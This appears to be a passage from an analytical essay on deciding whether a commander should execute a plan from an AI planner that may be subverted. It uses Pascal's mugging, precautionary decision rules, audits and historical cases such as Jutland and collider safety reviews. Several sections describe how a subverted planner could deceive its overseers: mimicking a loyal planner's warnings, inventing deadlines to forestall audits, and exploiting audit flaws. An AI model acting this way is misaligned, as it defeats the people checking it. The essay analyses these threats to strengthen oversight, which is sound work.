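An enemy could try to scare a cautious commander into giving up a good plan. In *Pascal's reverse-mugging*, a short LessWrong story, Pascal passes a tree of free apples that are worth $5 to him. A stranger claims the apples and says he will create and kill 3↑↑↑3 people if Pascal takes any. If Pascal gives in, he keeps his money but loses the apples. An army that dropped its planner because of a rumour would likewise lose its advantage.

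Military officers already worry about attacks on trust. Mary O'Brien, then the general in charge of US Air Force intelligence, warned that people would immediately lose confidence in an AI system if hackers corrupted its data, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An enemy could exploit this without changing any plans, by corrupting a few files and leaving traces for the staff to find. Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information in general, according to Defense One (2026). He expected this to make it harder for the country to unite against an attack.

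With L at 1,000 and q at 5%, the break-even credence is 2%. A commander who thinks there is a 1% chance that the planner is subverted would execute the plan, but evidence slightly more than twice as likely to come from a subverted planner as from a loyal one would reverse the decision. An enemy might not find it hard to forge such evidence. With L at a million, the break-even credence is 0.002%, so the commander would already have refused the plan and the enemy would not need to forge evidence.

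One defence is to ask who would spread the doubt. An enemy that had tampered with the planner would want people to trust it. Suppose the commander gives a 2% credence to tampering by this enemy, and that the enemy would spread a rumour half the time if it hadn't tampered with the planner but only 10% of the time if it had. Once the rumour arrives, the credence should fall to

0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.4%.

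The rumour is slightly good news, unless the enemy foresaw this reasoning and started the rumour to make the commander trust a planner that the enemy controls. The commander also learns nothing from it about any goals the planner acquired in training.

Reducing the planner's access is a stronger defence. With q at 0.5%, a rumour that raised p from 2% to 10% would still leave p below the break-even credence of 20%, and the enemy would need much better forgeries to push it past that point.

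A subverted planner could also frighten the commander into accepting its plan by claiming that refusal means national ruin. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* (2010) suggests that a person can defeat Yudkowsky's mugger with a firm policy of ignoring blackmail. The policy doesn't work against Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward rather than a threat. It doesn't work well against the planner either, because a warning about what the enemy will do isn't blackmail, and a loyal planner should give the same warning when it is true.

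But the warning can also be evidence against the planner. Suppose the commander initially sees a 1% chance that this is a war of survival and a 2% chance that the planner is subverted. In a war of survival, refusing would carry a 5% risk of a lasting loss. A loyal planner warns of ruin in 90% of wars of survival and 5% of other wars, while a subverted planner warns of ruin in every war. If q is 5% and L is 1,000, the warning changes the figures as follows.

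| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is a war of survival | 1% | 12% |
| Credence that the planner is subverted | 2% | 26% |
| r | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| Threshold for r | 0.15% | 0.7% |
| Better choice | Execute | Refuse |

The warning makes refusing look more dangerous, but it makes trusting the planner look even more dangerous, so a commander who would have executed the plan should now refuse it. A subverted planner could avoid this by warning only as often as a loyal one would. Its warning would then raise the chance of a war of survival to about 15% and leave p at 2%, and the commander would execute the plan. The staff should therefore estimate s from sources that the planner can't influence, such as the staff's own reports on the enemy's forces and aims.

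### Where the charge sticks

The argument is a case of Pascal's mugging when r is so small that only an unverifiable loss could justify refusing the plan. In the next table, the plan would save 8,000 lives and refusing it is not itself dangerous.

| r | Loss at which refusing breaks even | Is refusing Pascalian? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 million lives | No |
| One in a million | 8 billion lives, or about everyone now alive | No, if evidence supports the estimate |
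| One in a billion | 8 trillion lives | Usually, because nearly all the loss must fall on future people |
| One in 10 quadrillion | 80 quintillion lives | Yes |

The last row uses the credence that Bostrom's Pascal gave to his mugger. At that credence, the loss would have to be 8,000 times as large as the whole future population that Balfour's mugger promises to save. For probabilities between one in a million and one in a billion, much depends on whether anyone can support the estimate. A plan that saved more lives would raise these limits on r.

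Thinkers who would ignore very small probabilities set very different thresholds. Thorstad lists Condorcet's at about one in 100,000, Borel's at one in a million, and Monton's at 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. An r of 0.1% is above all three, so refusing at that level isn't a case of Pascal's mugging. It may still be a mistake, either because the loss is smaller than the commander thinks or because refusing is more dangerous than accepting.

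Leben's openly Pascalian argument against creating general AI treats any plausible risk of destroying humanity as decisive. The plausibility requirement excludes Pascal's mugging, since a mugger's claim to have magic powers wouldn't meet it. But once a risk counts as plausible, its size doesn't matter, so a 0.1% risk rules out the plan as firmly as a 50% risk. In the commander's finite formula, by contrast, every change in r affects the result.

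Leben thinks the infinite losses from creating AI and from going without it cancel out, so he concludes that finite benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease, make creating AI the better choice. He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which threaten a nuclear war but may also have prevented great wars since 1945. He calls the claim that they prevented wars highly contentious and doesn't defend it.

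The same steps would lead to a strange conclusion in war. Suppose r is 50% and s is 0.1%, and both are plausible. The infinite losses cancel, so the commander considers only the gain from the campaign and executes a plan with an even chance of permanently ending human control. With L at 1,000, the finite formula gives an expected value of −499.5 for executing the plan and −1 for refusing.

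## What rules have people used when a loss could not be undone?

Regulators, engineers and naval officers facing irreversible choices have often used rules other than maximizing expected value. Some of these rules are based on the worst outcome, while others involve giving something up to gain time or keep a way to reverse the decision. To compare the rules, suppose that L is 1,000 times G and that p and q are both 5%, so the plan carries a 0.25% risk of a lasting loss of control. Executing it has an expected value of about −1.5G, so the commander should refuse if refusing is safe.

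### Judging each option by its worst outcome

*Maximin* is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If executing the AI's plan could end human control for good, and refusing it could at most lose the campaign, the commander should refuse under this rule. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* connects rules of this kind with the maxim "Live to fight another day". The main objection is that maximin ignores probability. The commander would have to refuse even if the risk were one in a trillion and the plan could save eight million lives.

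John Rawls used maximin to defend his principles of justice, but he thought it was usually a poor rule. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, describe the unusual choice for which he considered it rational. People choose once between two well-defined kinds of society and cannot reverse the choice. They have no idea how likely they are to end up in the worst position, which would be acceptable in one society and intolerable in the other.

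In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who writes on climate change, built a precautionary principle on this reasoning. He recommends maximin only when decision makers lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees, and would find the other option's worst outcome unacceptable. The threat must also be realistic. According to Hopster, all scholars of precaution seem to agree on this requirement.

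A campaign over a minor border dispute might meet Gardiner's conditions, and his principle would then require the commander to refuse the AI's plan. A plan that would save thousands of soldiers wouldn't meet them, because those lives are a gain the commander ought to care about.

Even for the border dispute, the condition about probabilities is doubtful. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people who manage risks usually have only rough and contested probabilities, and must use them whenever doing nothing is just one option among others. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large trials behind them when they warned of disaster. A commander who can say that p is between 0.5% and 10% cannot make a precise calculation, but should not ignore probability altogether.

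*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes a milder kind of pessimism, in which people without precise probabilities should decide as if the unfavourable ones in their range were true. The commander would then set p at 10%, which gives executing the plan an expected value of about −4, and would refuse to execute it.

### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The version of Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility described earlier squares the chance of improving on the worst outcome. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (2019), Buchak also allows other functions of that chance, which express more or less caution. A function that leaves the chance unchanged gives ordinary expected value.

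Buchak illustrates this with a choice between careers in music and law. Success as a musician is worth 10 and has a 10% chance, success as a lawyer is worth 1 and has a 99% chance, and failure in either is worth 0. Music has a slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. Squaring the probabilities lowers the value of music to 0.1 and of law to about 0.98. Buchak thinks either choice is reasonable, because no argument shows how much a person should care about avoiding a bad life compared with having a chance of a wonderful one.

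She is stricter about choices made for other people. If we don't know how somebody feels about risk, she argues, we should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. A driver needs his passengers' permission to drive them with broken seat belts, but he doesn't need it to stop and fix the belts, even if that makes them late. She tentatively sets the limit of reasonable caution at giving the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much weight as the better half. Raising probabilities to the power of 2.5 comes close to this weighting.

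Her climate example shows that the weighting can reverse which policy ranks higher. One policy gives future people a 5% chance of an outcome worth −10,000 and otherwise an outcome worth 500. A more careful policy lowers the chance of disaster to 1%, but its good outcome is worth 0. Expected value favours the less careful policy, at −25 against −100. Weighting with the power of 2.5 changes the values to about −764 and −248, which makes the careful policy much better.

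A commander also chooses for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, including civilians and future generations. If refusing is safe, the same weighting lowers the highest acceptable risk from 0.1% to about 0.04%. The commander should therefore refuse the plan with a 0.25% risk, and also one with a 0.05% risk, which expected value would allow. The main objection, which Buchak acknowledges, is that nobody has settled which attitudes are reasonable, and a power of 5 would halve the limit again. Being late is also harmless in her seat belt example, but a commander who is late may lose the people the caution was meant to protect.

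Buchak points out that differences in caution matter less when people repeat a gamble many times, because good and bad luck average out. But fifty plans from one planner share a single risk, as in the earlier figures, so a cautious commander should treat the series largely as one gamble.

### A ceiling on the chance of ruin

Another rule forbids any plan whose risk of a lasting loss is above a fixed limit, whatever the plan would gain. A limit of one in 10,000 rules out the example plan, which carries 25 times that risk. With p at 5%, the commander could meet the limit by rewriting the plan until q was no higher than 0.2%.

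With a ceiling on risk, the staff doesn't need to know L, and a planner can't get past the limit by promising a greater victory. The army can also apply the ceiling to the total risk over years of use. If it never lets q rise above 0.2%, it stays within the ceiling even against a patient planner that makes only one attempt.

Choosing the ceiling is difficult. Calculating it from L and G reproduces the expected-value rule, but choosing it without them can give absurd results. With a limit of 0.01%, the commander would have to refuse a plan that saves a million lives at a risk of 0.011%, but could execute one that saves ten lives at a risk of 0.009%.

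Armies also need to decide which losses the ceiling covers, since a commander who applied it to every defeat could hardly fight. Taleb and colleagues restrict their own principle to systemic ruin, and LSE's *Risky Business* praises that restriction. If armies adopted it, the ceiling would apply to a permanent loss of human control but not to the loss of a campaign.

### When refusing is dangerous too

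Under all these rules, the commander should refuse the example plan if refusing is safe, although under Gardiner's this holds only when the campaign matters little. The rules lead to different choices if refusing has its own chance, s, of an equally bad loss. In the next table, s is 0.5%, twice the risk of executing the plan.

| Rule | Verdict when s = 0.5% | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Execute | Executing is worth −1.5 and refusing −5 |
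| Maximin | None | Both options have the same worst outcome |
| Gardiner's principle | None | No option has an acceptable worst outcome |
| Buchak's rule, with a power of 2.5 | Execute | The highest acceptable risk is about 0.54% |
| Ceiling of 0.01% | Refuse both | Both risks are above the ceiling |

Buchak's rule works best because it weights the danger of refusing the plan in the same way as the danger of executing it. Its limit of 0.54% is close to the 0.6% that expected value allows. A ceiling on risk needs a further rule for when every option exceeds it. The obvious rule, choosing the option with the lowest risk, would let a tiny difference in risk outweigh any number of soldiers' lives.

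Steigleder and his co-authors make a similar complaint about precaution in climate ethics. They criticise a principle that forbids risking a realistic catastrophe when people can avoid it at relatively low cost. They argue that there are no cheap and safe ways to avoid catastrophic climate change, and that some measures may themselves carry catastrophic risks. An ambitious policy might also provoke voters into electing a government that does nothing about emissions. Similarly, a commander who refused to use the planner could lose the job to an officer who would trust it completely.

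Pessimism about uncertain probabilities doesn't always favour refusing either. Suppose p could be as high as 10% and s as high as 1%. At those figures, executing is worth about −4 and refusing −10, so a commander who is pessimistic about both should execute. Pessimism favours refusing here only if the commander is more pessimistic about the planner than about the enemy.

### Paying to keep a choice open

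In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes two principles for regulators. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. When a harm would be irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option", giving up something now so that they can still prevent the harm later.

For a commander, such an option might be a second command network that the planner can't reach, with officers who know how to use it. Suppose the network reduces the gain by 10% and lowers q from 5% to 1%, because people could still disconnect the planner after the campaign. With p at 5%, the plan's expected value rises from −1.5 to about +0.4. Sunstein's principles would then support executing a plan that the other rules reject.

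The main objection is that the principles don't specify how much to give up to avoid an irreversible loss. They also give no clear answer when both choices could lead to one. For example, if the second network took soldiers away from defending the capital, the army would reduce the risk of one permanent loss but make another more likely.

In a 1974 article, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when people might later learn more about its value. Development can't be undone, so preserving the area keeps both options open. Arrow and Fisher showed that this gives people a reason to hold off on development, even if they aren't averse to risk.

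Suppose a dam would bring benefits of 10 but destroy a valley. The valley is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, so its average value is 9, and building now yields an average net gain of 1. If the owners wait a year, they lose 1 of the dam's benefits but learn the valley's true value. They then build if that value is 4, for a net gain of 5, and leave the valley alone if it is 14, for a gain of 0. Waiting is therefore worth 2.5 on average, compared with 1 for building now.

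An audit of the planner can work in the same way. Suppose it delays the campaign at a cost of 30% of the gain, passes every honest planner and catches 75% of subverted ones. If the planner fails, the commander uses the staff's plan, which is worth 0 on this scale. With p at 5%, 95% of planners are honest and pass, and another 1.25% are subverted and pass. With q at 5%, the risk of a lasting loss is 0.0125 × 0.05 = 0.0625%. The expected value of waiting is

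0.7 × (0.9625 − 0.000625) − 1,000 × 0.000625 ≈ +0.05.

Waiting for the audit is slightly better than refusing, which is worth 0, and much better than executing now, which is worth −1.5. If the audit caught only 70% of subverted planners, or failed 10% of honest ones, waiting would be worth slightly less than 0.

| Credence that the planner is subverted | Execute now | Wait for the audit | Best choice |
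|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | +0.75 | +0.63 | Execute now |
| 2% | About 0 | +0.44 | Wait |
| 5% | −1.5 | +0.05 | Wait |
| 10% | −4.0 | −0.60 | Refuse |

Waiting helps most at 2%, where executing and refusing are almost equally good, so the audit's result can change the decision with little loss. At 0.5%, the danger is too small to justify the delay. At 10%, so many subverted planners would pass the audit that the plan would be too risky even after a pass.

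A commander may also be able to execute the plan in stages. Suppose the army first seizes a port, which brings 0.4 of the gain and gives the planner no new access. The planner then schedules supplies, for another 0.4 of the gain, with q at 0.1%. Finally, the army connects all its command networks to the planner, for the last 0.2, with q at 4.9%. With p still at 5%, the port is worth 0.4, the supply stage about 0.35 and the connection about −2.25. The whole plan is worth −1.5, but a commander who stops before connecting the networks gets about +0.75, far more than the audit gives.

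Proceeding in stages works only if an army can stop halfway without disaster. Grant's march on Vicksburg would have been a poor candidate, because his army might have been destroyed if it had stopped between two enemy forces without its supply lines. A subverted planner could also put the dangerous step first, or make the earlier stages useless without it. Success in the early stages is little evidence of loyalty if the planner is waiting until the last one to betray the army.

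Stages, audits and spare networks are cautious habits rather than a formula for making decisions. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule can capture what people mean by precaution, and that a set of practices from navigation matches their intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does. A commander could use several of these habits without deciding which theory of risk is true.

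War often leaves too little time for them. The enemy may move, reinforce its defences or discover the plan, and a landing that depends on the tide can't wait for an audit. In the earlier example, a delay that reduced the gain by 40% would be worth about −0.05, so the commander should refuse at once. A delay could also increase the chance of permanent defeat, compared with starting the staff's plan immediately. An increase of one in 10,000 would add an expected loss of 0.1, twice the value of the audit.

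An army can do some of this work in peacetime by auditing the planner. A plan written during the war would still need to be checked, but the staff would have fewer questions left to answer. The commander should also find out where the deadline comes from. If the staff's own reports show that enemy reinforcements will arrive on Thursday, the need for speed is real. If the planner is the only source for the deadline, it might be there to prevent an audit.

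### The Grand Fleet, 1914–16

Admiral John Jellicoe commanded the Grand Fleet, Britain's main battle fleet, from August 1914 until November 1916. Winston Churchill, who headed the Admiralty when the war began, later wrote in *The World Crisis* that Jellicoe was the only man on either side who could lose the war in an afternoon. The fleet kept Germany under blockade without having to win a battle, and its destruction could have exposed Britain to starvation or invasion.

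Jellicoe told the Admiralty in a letter of 30 October 1914 that if the German battle fleet turned away from him, he would assume it was leading him over mines or submarines and would not follow. He knew this might look like refusing battle, so he asked for approval in advance, and the Admiralty gave it.

The British and German fleets met off Jutland on 31 May 1916. Jellicoe, the British commander, had 28 modern battleships and the Germans had 16. When German destroyers attacked with torpedoes that evening, he turned his battleships away and lost contact, and the German fleet got home during the night. Britain lost 14 ships and about 6,000 men, and Germany lost 11 ships and about 2,500 men. Critics accused Jellicoe of throwing away a great victory, but Britain's blockade of Germany continued.

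His reasoning resembles the argument for refusing the plan, because in his view a victory would have added little to Britain's existing control of the sea, while a defeat could have been decisive. The size of the gain is debatable, since destroying the German fleet might have made it easier to attack submarine bases and send supplies to Russia.

Unlike a commander whose country is already losing, Jellicoe also had a safe alternative, since the blockade worked whether or not he fought. He feared mines and torpedoes from an open enemy. His advisers could be wrong, but he had no reason to think that any of them wanted the fleet to sink. An army could still copy the timing of his rule by setting a limit on its planner's access before a war starts. Jellicoe settled his rule with his superiors 19 months before the battle, which made it harder to change in the excitement of a possible victory.

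### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, physicists working on the atomic bomb considered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the fire might spread around the world. Edward Teller raised the possibility at a meeting in Berkeley led by J. Robert Oppenheimer, who took it to Arthur Compton, the head of that part of the project. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think that such a fire couldn't sustain itself.

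The best-known written study, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Emil Konopinski, C. Marvin and Teller, dates from August 1946, a year after the first test. They compared the energy fusion would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. Even on assumptions that greatly favoured ignition, the losses were larger. The ratio of energy lost to energy released fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at temperatures far beyond those of the bombs then under consideration. They still recommended more work, because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

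The limit of three in a million, which Hendrycks and his co-authors would like governments to adopt for AI, has a weaker basis. It comes from the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 account of an interview with Compton. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been higher than about three in a million, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. Bethe denied this in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1976, writing that there had never been such a probability because the calculations showed that ignition was impossible. The 1946 study compares energies and gives no probability either. The figure may be Compton's own way of expressing how safe he wanted to be, or a misunderstanding.

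In his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), Compton recalled thinking that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to run a chance of ending humanity with the atomic bomb, because he considered extinction much worse than conquest. This is the opposite of "Better dead than Red", and it fits the earlier calculation in which conquest is a smaller loss than losing control to AI.

A limit of three in a million would be extremely strict for the commander. With p at 2%, it would allow only plans with q below 0.015%. The physicists could aim for such a limit because they were studying a natural process, which doesn't change when someone examines it and which other people could calculate independently. The scientists who advised Compton also shared the risk, since the fire would have killed them too.

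### Collider reviews and flawed safety arguments

Particle colliders raised a similar fear at the end of the twentieth century. Critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter, and later that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN might create a black hole. Physicists answered mainly with evidence from cosmic rays, which for billions of years have caused collisions at least as violent without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. One influential analysis put the risk from strange matter at less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran.

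Such a small number may be less informative than it looks. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only if its argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in a million. The total risk is then about 1,000 times the reported one, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

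One in 1,000 is not an unreasonably high estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and his co-authors cite a statistical model which estimated that 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the weapon's designers neglected the contribution of lithium-7 in their model, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

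The RHIC argument had about 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give it about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but this is poor evidence because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion a year, lower than the original estimate. The case shows that experts can miss a flaw in an important safety argument, although correcting this one did not reveal any danger.

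Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made three arguments that the Large Hadron Collider was safe, in case one of them failed. Black holes small enough for the collider to make should evaporate. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced similar ones that stopped inside the Earth. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter or similar ones would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Giddings and Mangano gave no probability of disaster in their paper. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano mentioned figures below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, but the chance that a physicist has made a mistake is far higher.

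Ord and his co-authors used an illustrative ceiling of 1,000 expected deaths to test whether this was enough. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it would be too bold to assume a figure that low without further argument. That seems too demanding, because even if the proof of safety were flawed, a disaster would still require nature to behave in a very particular way that nobody has observed. But they are right that the report's own number can't settle the question.

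They acknowledge that their reasoning applies to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million. They recommend independent replication, several separate arguments, and a "red team" that tries to make the case for danger.

The same correction applies to an audit of the planner. Suppose p is 2% and q is 5%, so the risk before the audit is 0.1%. The auditors report that it is now one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their argument is flawed, in which case the risk is still 0.1%. That makes the overall risk about 11 in a million. With L at 1,000, the commander can still execute the plan. With L at a million, executing and refusing would be about equally good if the auditors' figure were right, but at the corrected figure the commander should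 refuse.

Even this correction may be far too small, because Ord and his co-authors exclude deliberate fraud. The physicists who reviewed the colliders may have wanted the experiments to go ahead, and that could have biased them, but none of them stood to gain if a collider created a black hole. A subverted planner might aim to cause the lasting loss, which would give it a reason to look for mistakes in the audit and write a plan that exploited them.

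Suppose 2% of planners are subverted and the audit is wrong in 1% of cases. If the errors are random, a subverted planner passes 1% of the time, and the remaining risk is 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 100,000. If all the errors involve subverted planners, half of those planners pass, and the risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.05, or one in 2,000. The audit's overall error rate is the same in both cases, but the risk is 50 times as great when the planner causes the errors.
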